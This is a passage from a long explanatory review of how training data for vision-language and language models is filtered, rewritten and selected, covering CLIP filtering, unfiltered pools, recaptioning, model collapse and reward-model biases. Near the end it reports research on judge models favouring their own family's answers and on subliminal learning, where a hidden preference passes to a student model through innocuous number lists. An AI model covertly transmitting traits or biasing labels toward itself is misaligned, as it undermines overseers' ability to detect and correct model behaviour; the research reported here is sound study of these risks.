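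Developers can avoid part of the trade-off by applying the language filter late. One model spent five-sixths of its training on the translated data and the last sixth on English-only data. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, nearly the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about 2 points higher.

### CLIP filtering at a larger scale

The language rule is easy to reverse because curators know exactly what it removes. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) also tested a CLIP filter and studied what a model gains from much more unfiltered data in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*.

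Researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs without any quality or language filter and drew a random tenth of them for comparison. Every model processed 100 billion examples during training, including repeats, so those trained on the smaller dataset saw each pair ten times. For the largest model, using the full dataset raised ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%. Across the standard Western-centred tests, the difference was not statistically significant.

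Performance on tests of cultural diversity clearly improved. Accuracy at guessing where a photograph of a household object came from rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Languages with little data also gained more than common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up only 0.036% of the data, or roughly 4 million pairs in the smaller dataset and 36 million in the larger one. The largest model's accuracy at finding the right picture for a Telugu caption rose from 15.6% to 20.4%.

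To test the filter, the team used OpenAI's CLIP to select 5 billion pairs with English captions. They compared this dataset with a random English sample of the same size, so neither language nor the amount of data can explain the differences in the table.

| Test | Random, 1 billion examples seen | CLIP-filtered, 1 billion seen | Random, 30 billion seen | CLIP-filtered, 30 billion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
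| ImageNet | 65.3% | 68.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Naming landmarks | 34.5% | 38.9% | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| Guessing the country (GeoDE) | 15.7% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 21.8% |
| Guessing the location (Dollar Street) | 15.1% | 11.1% | 27.5% | 17.2% |

With little training, CLIP filtering helped on ImageNet and on landmarks. With 30 times as much training, it barely helped on ImageNet and hurt on landmarks. Its disadvantage on the two location tests grew to about 10 points.

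LAION's models had also been worse than OpenAI's at guessing where a photo was taken, but the two training sets differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the filter. This comparison isolates the filter's effect better because both sets came from the same pool. CLIP may be discarding captions that name a place the picture doesn't clearly show, and a model would learn from those captions what kitchens or streets look like in a particular country.

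A filter model trained on multilingual web data can also remove what a later model needs to recognise places. Wang and colleagues trained such a filter and used it to select another 5 billion pairs. After 30 billion examples, the model trained on this selection named 29.8% of landmarks and identified the country correctly 13.2% of the time, worse than with CLIP filtering.

CLIP filtering did not make every social measure worse. One test measured how unevenly each model assigned the labels "Male" and "Female" to random ImageNet pictures. The imbalance was 31 points for the model trained on the random sample and 14 for the model trained on CLIP-filtered data, although the second figure varied between 11 and 27 during training. Hong and colleagues had found that CLIP filtering lowers the share of female-labelled faces, so a dataset's composition doesn't always predict the bias of a model trained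 on it.

### Selecting with a word list

Curators can also select data without a filter model. MetaCLIP, which Xu, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), selects image-caption pairs whose captions contain an entry from a published word list, and limits how many pairs it takes for the most frequent entries. OpenAI used search queries in a similar way to gather CLIP's training data.

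Suppose the limit is 20,000 pairs per entry, and "hotel" appears in 4 million captions and "samovar" in 5,000. The program keeps every samovar caption but only one in 200 hotel captions. Rare subjects therefore have the highest pass rates, which is the opposite of exclusion amplification. The program could keep Rosa's caption because it contains the word "Lisbon", while the hotel advertisement would be one of millions it could choose from.

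But the program doesn't process the picture, so it can't detect whether Rosa's caption is paired with a photograph of her or of a bicycle. It also ignores any subject missing from the list, though readers of the list can spot such gaps.

An English list would still favour English captions. Meta CLIP 2 (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to data from around the world. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of balancing, raising seven rare languages from a combined 0.8% of the training data to 1% each. The model got better at matching pictures with captions in those languages and slightly worse in the common ones. Its average score across all languages rose, which the researchers say agrees with Meta CLIP 2's findings.

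### The best threshold depends on the computing budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that curators can't choose a threshold without knowing how long the model will train. They developed a formula to predict the best threshold for image-text models, and concluded that looser filtering is better with a lot of compute.

One reason is repetition. From a pool of 10 billion pairs, a strict filter might keep the best 1 billion and a loose one 5 billion. A model that trains on 1 billion examples goes through the strict filter's pairs once. If it trains on 30 billion, it goes through them 30 times and learns less with every pass. The loose filter's extra pairs are worse on average, but including them cuts the 30 passes to 6.

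Wang and colleagues used filtered and random datasets of equal size, so repetition can't explain why CLIP filtering's advantage on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4. A model that trains for longer may get more out of noisy pairs.

### A text pool that beat its filters

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested training language models with no filter at all. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

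The researchers drew 670 million tokens at random from the 240 trillion that the DCLM project had extracted from Common Crawl, then applied five of DCLM's filters to them.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
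| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and other simple rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates, cut further by a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, for anywhere from a fraction of a pass through the data to many passes. The main measure was loss, meaning how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over three collections of text.

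With little compute, the unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets, but with more compute, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. Larger models reached that point sooner. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing better on the unfiltered pool than on the versions made with the first four filters, even after 100 billion training tokens.

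This result is more impressive because the test texts were the kinds that filters are supposed to favour. One of the three collections was FineWeb-Edu, which a quality classifier had selected, another was C4, a cleaned English web dataset, and the third was a set of synthetic texts. Training on the unfiltered pool also gave better predictions in English, although the English filter had rejected more than 70% of its tokens.

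The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, the length of a hundred or so novels, so it may have lost because there was too little data. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested the DCLM-Baseline filter with 100 million tokens of training data, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. A large enough model still did better when trained on the pool.

They also deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with the words shuffled. Both kinds hurt small models, but the random strings did less harm as models got larger. The shuffled pages helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens, unless they outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. From a shuffled copy of "The capital of France is Paris", a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

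This supports the view that scale outweighs noise, which DataComp's image experiments had seemed to weaken. Those experiments used a fixed training budget, and Mohri and colleagues also found that filtering helped when the budget was limited.

### Why a larger model can tolerate junk

The paper offers a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose the data mixes several tasks, some useful and some junk, and a linear model has to learn them all. The model's rank r is the number of independent patterns it can represent. If the tasks together contain ρ patterns, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest error the model can reach is:

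unavoidable noise + σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_ρ

The model learns the strongest patterns and leaves out the rest. If r is small, a strong junk pattern can displace a weaker useful one. If r is at least ρ, the model can learn every pattern, and the junk does no harm beyond using compute.

This explanation assumes that the tasks use completely separate inputs, so a large enough model can always tell junk from useful text. Unlike random strings of letters, false statements in ordinary prose are not easy to recognise as junk.

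For false statements, the paper has another model, which predicts an answer from similar examples in the training data. Let P be the share of those examples that give the right answer. If a filter keeps a share a of the right examples and a share b of the wrong ones, the share that is right after filtering is:

P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

Filtering helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right text than of the wrong text. Suppose 90% of the relevant web text on a question is right. A filter that keeps 10% of the right text and 5% of the wrong text raises that figure to about 95%. A filter that keeps 8% of the right text and 10% of the wrong text lowers it to about 88%. A filter that rewards style could lower it in this way if false claims on the subject tend to be more polished than true ones.

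### From a small pool to all of Common Crawl

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny next to Common Crawl. To test whether the result held at larger scales, Mohri and colleagues compared the raw pool with RefinedWeb again, using pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Models needed disproportionately more training on larger pools before they outperformed models trained on filtered data. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three through a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten through the largest pool. Larger models needed fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters never outperformed its filtered counterpart on the largest pool.

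The researchers then estimated the compute needed for the whole 240 trillion tokens, using the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter for each training token. For each model size, they calculated the size of the pool that would just beat RefinedWeb, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes through the pool. They fitted a line to each set of results on logarithmic scales and extended it to 240 trillion tokens. Both estimates were about 10³⁰ operations.

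The agreement offers limited reassurance because the two estimates describe very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, the formula implies that 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for roughly 40 passes through Common Crawl. With four passes, the same number of operations would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Each line is also based on only one point per model size. Ten passes through the largest pool with the 1-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to more than a billion times the compute of that run.

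The estimate also applies only to RefinedWeb's filter, which consists of simple rules. The team did not repeat the calculation for quality classifiers like those used for DCLM or FineWeb-Edu.

### How far away 10³⁰ operations is

Current models use far less compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) adds in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone would have used even less. A few models may have used more, but 10²⁶ operations is still only one ten-thousandth of the estimated crossing point.

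Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. Kaplan says fast algorithmic progress is why Anthropic's models achieve so much with so little compute. Better algorithms could also lower the crossing point, but nobody has measured whether they improve training on unfiltered data more than training on filtered data.

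Developers also have reasons to stay below the crossing point. A very large model is expensive to run for every user, so they often train a smaller one for longer. In the experiments, junk data hurt small models the most.

Developers may well loosen their filters' thresholds long before they stop filtering. The full DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, fewer than a standard formula gives for training a model with a trillion parameters. A developer who needs more text can repeat the pages the filter kept or add pages it rejected, and adding rejected pages becomes more attractive as the number of repetitions grows.

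### Lower loss and better models

The case for unfiltered text rests mainly on loss. Mohri and colleagues chose loss because it gives smoother results than question-answering tests and tends to predict scores on them. They also ran three easy tests of common sense and school science, which showed roughly the same trends but with much more noise.

However, loss and test scores can diverge, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* showed with school science questions. A developer who cares most about such questions might keep a filter even if it does worse on average loss.

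Later training can also matter more than a small difference in loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains without changing the pretrained model's loss. The filtering experiments stopped after pretraining, so they don't show whether the unfiltered pool would keep its advantage after later training.

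### What stays in without a filter

Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if it reads often enough that the capital is Copenhagen. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had the language model GPT-5 mini classify them. On average, 2 to 6 pages per question supported the correct answer, and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it.

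This is reassuring for astronomy and medical genetics, two of the four subjects. But the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, which made the pages easier to find. The balance could be much worse for vaccines or elections, because far more people have a motive to publish false claims about them than about the moons of Jupiter.

More compute doesn't remove prejudice from the data either. Wang and colleagues' largest model, trained on unfiltered pairs, assigned the label "Male" to random pictures about 85% of the time with 10 billion pairs and 87% with 100 billion.

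Harmful material can also be accurate. An abuse image may have a fitting caption, and a page may give correct instructions for making a weapon. A model that predicts such material well gets a lower loss, so loss can't be used to detect the harm. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. That argument depends on the later removal working, and it doesn't justify keeping illegal images or people's private details.

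In the largest image experiment, Wang and colleagues still filtered their "unfiltered" 100 billion image-text pairs before training, using one program to remove harmful images and another to remove personal information.

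## Rewritten data and repeated curation over generations

When a good picture comes with a bad caption, curators can keep the picture and have a model write a new caption. Developers of language models can similarly have a model restate a web page in cleaner prose. If the output of a model trained on such data later enters another training set, errors and biases may grow from one generation of models to the next.

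### New captions for discarded pictures

Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, tried to recover useful pictures that CLIP filtering discards because of their captions. They captioned pictures from CommonPool with BLIP2, a model that writes a caption from the picture alone. In one method, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, with their original captions, and wrote new captions for the rest. They then added the recaptioned pairs that scored above the same cutoff.

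| Captions used for training | ImageNet, pool of 128 million | ImageNet, pool of 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unfiltered | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| Original, top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| BLIP2, unfiltered | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Original top 30% plus filtered BLIP2 | 31.7% | 59.8% |

Replacing every caption worked slightly better than CLIP filtering on the smaller pool, but was 9 points worse on the larger one. The benefit of the mixture shrank from 4.4 points on the smaller pool to 2 on the larger. At every scale, the new captions helped more with matching pictures and texts.

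Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet gains shrink partly because BLIP2's captions are too alike. A typical BLIP2 caption is longer than a web caption, and more of its words describe something visible. But a large set of BLIP2 captions contains fewer different three-word sequences than an equally large set of web captions, and the gap widens as the sets grow.

Training BLIP2 further on human-written COCO captions raised its score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7. It also cut the number of different three-word sequences in a million captions from 2.72 million to 1.97 million. A CLIP model trained on the new captions scored 22.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% for one trained on the original BLIP2's captions, although it was better at retrieval. A captioner with a higher test score therefore doesn't always produce better training data, much as a more accurate CLIP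 model isn't always a better filter.

Some of the new captions also change facts. A car seller had written "2003 Mercedes-Benz C240 sedan, Leather, MUST BE SEEN - $6199", and BLIP2 produced "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", which gets the model year wrong and omits the price and the leather. For an aerial photograph of a house with a pool, BLIP2 replaced the street address with a different one, which it probably couldn't have worked out from the picture. In other cases BLIP2 corrected a mismatch. One original caption described a wooden egg, but the picture showed a "more info" button, and BLIP2 described the button.

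Recaptioning can also reduce a bias. A model trained on CLIP-filtered original captions identified gender correctly in 88.8% of test pictures of white men and 47.1% of those of white women. For a model trained on filtered captions generated by BLIP2, the figures were 73.7% and 70.8%. The gap nearly closed, partly because the second model was less accurate for white men.

### A kingbird becomes a small bird

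In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) wrote new captions for all 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B, the dataset that the DataComp team's best filter selected. Their captioner combined a Llama 3 model with CLIP's image encoder. The new captions were about five times as long as the originals.

One picture was originally captioned "Western Kingbird". The new caption describes "a small, gray and yellow bird" with a black beak, perched on a brown branch. It says much more about the picture, but a model can no longer learn from this pair what a western kingbird looks like. The same captioner would probably describe Rosa as an elderly woman shelling beans and leave out her name and Lisbon.

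GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, gave the new captions 4.14 out of 5 and the originals 3.71. But GPT-4V was instructed to judge only quality, fluency and fit with the picture, so a caption lost no points for leaving out the species. The loss of detail became visible when Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on different mixtures.

| Share of original captions | ImageNet | Finding the right caption for a COCO photograph |
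|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% |

Missing names probably explain some of the fall to 36.0%, since ImageNet's labels are names, including those of many bird species. The captions' length may also explain some of it, because earlier work had found that training on long texts hurts CLIP's classification. The researchers chose a mix with 80% original captions, which kept most of the retrieval gain and lowered the ImageNet score by half a point.

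### Rewriting web text

A model that rewrites a web page works from the original text, so it can preserve names and dates that a captioner would have to guess. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used the language model Mistral-7B to paraphrase pages from C4, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information from longer ones. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, which sped up pretraining about threefold.

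They kept the originals because models trained only on rewritten text were much worse at predicting some kinds of ordinary text, including books and online discussions. Those kinds of text contain symbols and styles that the paraphrases lacked.

Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting adds no new knowledge and only helps a model learn faster. They compared vectors of the original and rewritten passages and found that the meanings were close. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 34.1% with original text to 44.0% with rewritten text. They suggest that the rewriting model had corrected some misconceptions. If so, it added knowledge it had learned elsewhere, and it could add its own errors too. Comparing vectors is a weak check for such additions, since two car advertisements that differ only in the model year would have very similar vectors.

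Nvidia rewrote text on a far larger scale for the dataset described in *Nemotron-CC*. A model with 12 billion parameters rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise. It also turned high-quality pages into questions and answers, summaries, and lists of facts to produce more training text. Rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens.

Replacing the low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. A drop of that size could be due to chance. Nvidia's researchers say such drops may be a sign that rewriting introduced misinformation, and that they did not check the new text against the originals. A quality classifier applied afterwards might miss such errors because of the preference for Wikipedia style that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured.

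The Chinese company Moonshot AI did check rewritten text for accuracy when preparing training data for an open-weight model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the company split long documents into chunks, rewrote each chunk with the preceding text as context, and compared the meaning of every rewritten passage with its source. To test the method, the company trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text and asked it short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Ten passes through the original text gave an accuracy of 23.8%. Ten passes through one rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass through each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%, so most of the gain came from the first rewriting.

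The team rewrote each of its larger collections at most twice. The report's description of the pretraining data doesn't state how much of the 15.5 trillion tokens was rewritten. It lists factual accuracy, hallucinations and unintended toxicity among the remaining problems.

### How much rewritten text is useful

Rewriting takes computing power that developers could instead use for longer training. *RePro* (2025) compares the two uses. One model trained on rewritten web text, and another trained for longer on the best 40% of the original text, so that the total compute was equal. The model trained on rewritten text did better in all five categories of tests.

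*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison, with more than 1,000 trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than original text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than the original. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, close to Nvidia's share.

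Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbooks from scratch, given only topics taken from the web. Models trained only on these textbooks were clearly worse at predicting many kinds of text. Rewriting models with more than about 8 billion parameters were not reliably better than models of that size. A high share of rewritten text in the training data hurt larger successor models more than smaller ones, so a mixture chosen with small models may contain too much of it for a large one.

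The speed-up may be smaller for developers who already filter well, because the original text in this study was unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting removes noise, as filtering does, and the study doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of new wording.

### When a bias compounds

These experiments cover one round of rewriting. Whether a bias grows over many rounds depends on where each generation's data comes from.

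Take a pool in which pictures of men outnumber pictures of women by 1.42 to 1, as in the CommonPool audit, and a filter that passes pictures of men 1.15 times as often. After filtering, the ratio is:

1.42 × 1.15 ≈ 1.63

If each generation of curators applies the same filter to a fresh pool with the original ratio, the ratio after filtering will be 1.63 every time. The filter is biased in each generation, but the bias doesn't accumulate.

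The effect of filtering can build up if model output re-enters the pool. Suppose an image generator trains on the filtered pictures and reproduces their proportions exactly, and its pictures then make up all or half of the next pool. The numbers in the table are hypothetical.

| Round | Fresh pool every time | Half fresh pictures, half model output | Model output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
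| 2 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 2.16 |

If the pool contains only model output, the ratio of men to women grows by 15% every round without limit. The share of men rises from 59% in the original pool to 68% after three rounds. If half the pool is fresh, the ratio levels off at about 1.87 because the fresh pictures lower it each round.

A bias can also grow on fresh pools if the filter becomes more biased, for instance because developers retrain it on its own selections. To match the last column, the filter's relative pass rate would have to rise from 1.15 to 1.32 and then 1.52. Retraining wouldn't necessarily cause this, because a CLIP model trained on more pictures of men learns to match pictures with captions, which need not make it give men's pictures higher scores. Fang and colleagues doubted that repeated filtering would produce better filters, but they did not test how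 it would affect the filters' biases.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* describes a "flywheel" that could meet both conditions, in which better data produces better language models, which then write better synthetic data and judge quality better. Mistakes could spread through the same cycle, although the original web text that makes up 70% of the dataset would limit them.

### Repeated selection by a reward

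*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people or programs select which of a model's outputs the next model learns from. The image generator Midjourney, for example, produces four pictures for each request, and users choose their favourite to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only these favourites.

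In the mathematical model, a generator produces K candidates, and a selector picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward, meaning how much the selector likes it. The next generator trains only on the picks. If K is very large and the generator learns its training data perfectly, the probability p of producing a particular picture x changes in each round as follows:

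new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old generator's output)

Each round multiplies the probability by e^r again, so after t rounds the original probability has been multiplied by e^(t·r), apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last column of the table follows the same rule. A relative pass rate of 1.15 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.14. Three rounds triple it to 0.42, which gives a factor of 1.52.

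The average of e^r rises as long as the pictures differ in reward. In the end, only those with the highest reward remain. The process is slower when the number of candidates, K, is small, because a picture's probability can grow by at most a factor of K per round.

This kind of selection has the same effect as training a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. More rounds of selection correspond to a weaker penalty. People who save only the pictures they like may therefore be unintentionally training future models to suit their taste.

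Ferbach and colleagues also tested a selector with no preference for any subject. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 pictures and they selected 2,500, favouring those a separate classifier recognised most confidently. The class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

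### What real data prevents

Mixing in real data limits this drift. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal when two-thirds of the training data in each round was real, although the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on the drift. Let λ be the amount of selected output per unit of real data. If λ is smaller than 1 / (K − 1), the distance between the generator's output and the real data never exceeds:

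−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With four candidates, the condition holds as long as selected output makes up less than a quarter of the training data. Above that share, the theorem doesn't establish whether the drift is limited. Real data keeps the bias from growing indefinitely, as the half-fresh pool does in the table, but doesn't remove it.

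Two later studies do not assume that the selector is fixed and well-meaning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments in which attackers manipulate the selection, and finds that limited real data is not enough to defend against them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's preferences change along with the model's output, which is closer to the case of a filter that changes from one generation to the next. The paper identifies drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as the main risks, and offers a way to choose which real data to add and how much.

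Model collapse can happen without selection. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which cites a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues on the danger, defines it as the gradual decline of generative models trained repeatedly on their own output. It attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Suppose each picture a generator produces has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a samovar, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those pictures. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows a samovar, which would leave the successor with no examples to learn from.

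The usual reply is that developers keep their old data. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse occurs when synthetic data replaces real data, but not when it accumulates alongside the real data. The samovar pictures stay in the original dataset, so each new model can learn from them.

This reply convincingly answers the prediction that models will inevitably decay, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone, because the synthetic part grows too large. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also leaves the study of human-filtered generated data to future work, and Ferbach and colleagues found growing bias in that case.

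In Kang and colleagues' experiments, mixtures with model-written textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict, while rewritten web text showed no decline at the scales they studied. Starting each rewrite from a real page probably helps prevent a decline. But they tested only one round of rewriting, and a page that models rewrite five times in a row could lose a little more of the original each time.

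### Loops in CLIP filtering

None of these studies measured how a bias changes over several generations of CLIP filtering. Nicolicioiu and colleagues came closest. They had a CLIP model repeatedly filter its own training data, but they tracked the model's accuracy, not the make-up of the selected data. Ferbach and colleagues ran a real curation loop, but with a different kind of filter and on small images.

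CLIP can't create a feedback loop by itself, because it produces scores rather than pictures or captions. Captioners and image generators can, and parts of such a loop already exist. BLIP2's training data included LAION-400M, which was selected using OpenAI's CLIP, and captions written by BLIP2's predecessor. Nguyen and colleagues then used BLIP2 to write new captions and OpenAI's CLIP to filter them. The pictures still came from the web, so repeating this process would not compound an imbalance between men and women in them, but it could narrow the language of the captions each time.

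Generated pictures are also entering the pool, and Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B already contains some. To test whether a bias compounds, researchers would have to train a generator on CLIP-filtered pairs, add a known amount of its output to the pool, filter again, and record each group's share after every round. They would also need to run the same filter on fresh data to distinguish a bias that grows from a shift that stays the same size each time.

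## Preference labels, reward models and traits carried by selected data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from web text, and developers later use preference pairs to teach it which answers to give. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Models now write many of these answers and supply many of the labels, so a later model trained on these pairs may pick up the earlier models' leanings as well as their judgement of quality.

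### How preference pairs steer a successor

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, made 260,000 preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the answers, because the method assumes the larger model's answer is better. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. The last 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

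Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual training method turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

chance that A is the better answer = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until the chosen answers win as often as possible. The developers then train the successor to write answers that score high, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the result for each answer y is:

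new p(y) = old p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ferbach and colleagues' formula for repeated selection has the same form. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4. A slight but consistent leaning in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the successor.

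Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the successor without a reward model, by raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The successor learns from whatever consistently distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. If the chosen answers are more accurate and also longer, it learns to write longer answers too.

### Love, freedom and the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the base model's values remain after this training, using ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama.

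Their method asks a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Earlier work applied it to two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

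The new study used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that experts had sorted into two groups, individual achievement ("success", "skills") and relationships ("friends", "family"). Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma reward models did, and relationship words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead, so the scores don't just reflect how common the words are in each base model's training data.

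The differences were moderate. On average, both Gemma and Llama reward models had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for Llama. Gemma models averaged five relationship words and no achievement words, while Llama models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models before any preference training. Pretrained Llama ranked achievement words higher among its likely answers than pretrained Gemma did. They also compared chat models from both families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

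The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Across runs with different amounts of data, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to mitigate it. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its values too.

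Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training cannot readily overcome these biases. Their own experiments support a weaker claim, since enough data did reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. They also tested one-word answers, while reward models usually score long replies, and they infer the effect on a successor from the highest-scoring words. But a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark results would not see the difference, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer and a test of accuracy can't detect a preference for one of them. ImageNet could not detect the loss of non-English captions for the same reason.

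### Judges that prefer their own kind

Developers can also ask an ordinary language model to compare two answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which these models favoured their own answers, answers in a similar style and answers that resembled their training data. The order and length of the answers also affected the models' choices.

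Suppose a judge model compares answers from two equally good models and picks the one from its own family 60% of the time. That family supplies 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, so DPO trains the successor to write more like that family, even though its answers are no better. Hong and colleagues measured similar differences in pass rates for CLIP, and curators could find this one in the same way, by counting how often each model's answers win. To find out whether the wins are deserved, they would need people to rate a sample of the pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer.

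Researchers have proposed combining several judges to reduce such biases. This works best when the judges are biased in different ways. Judges trained on similar web text may share some mistakes, which a majority vote would then preserve.

### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Someone reading the winning answers might notice a shared style, but subliminal learning leaves no such sign in the data. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

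The researchers use a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to make the teacher model favour cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards every reply that contains anything else. The researchers train the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student can then be much more likely to name cats than it was before training.

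Reading the data doesn't help identify the animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that Cloud and colleagues showed that language models could not work it out from the number lists either.

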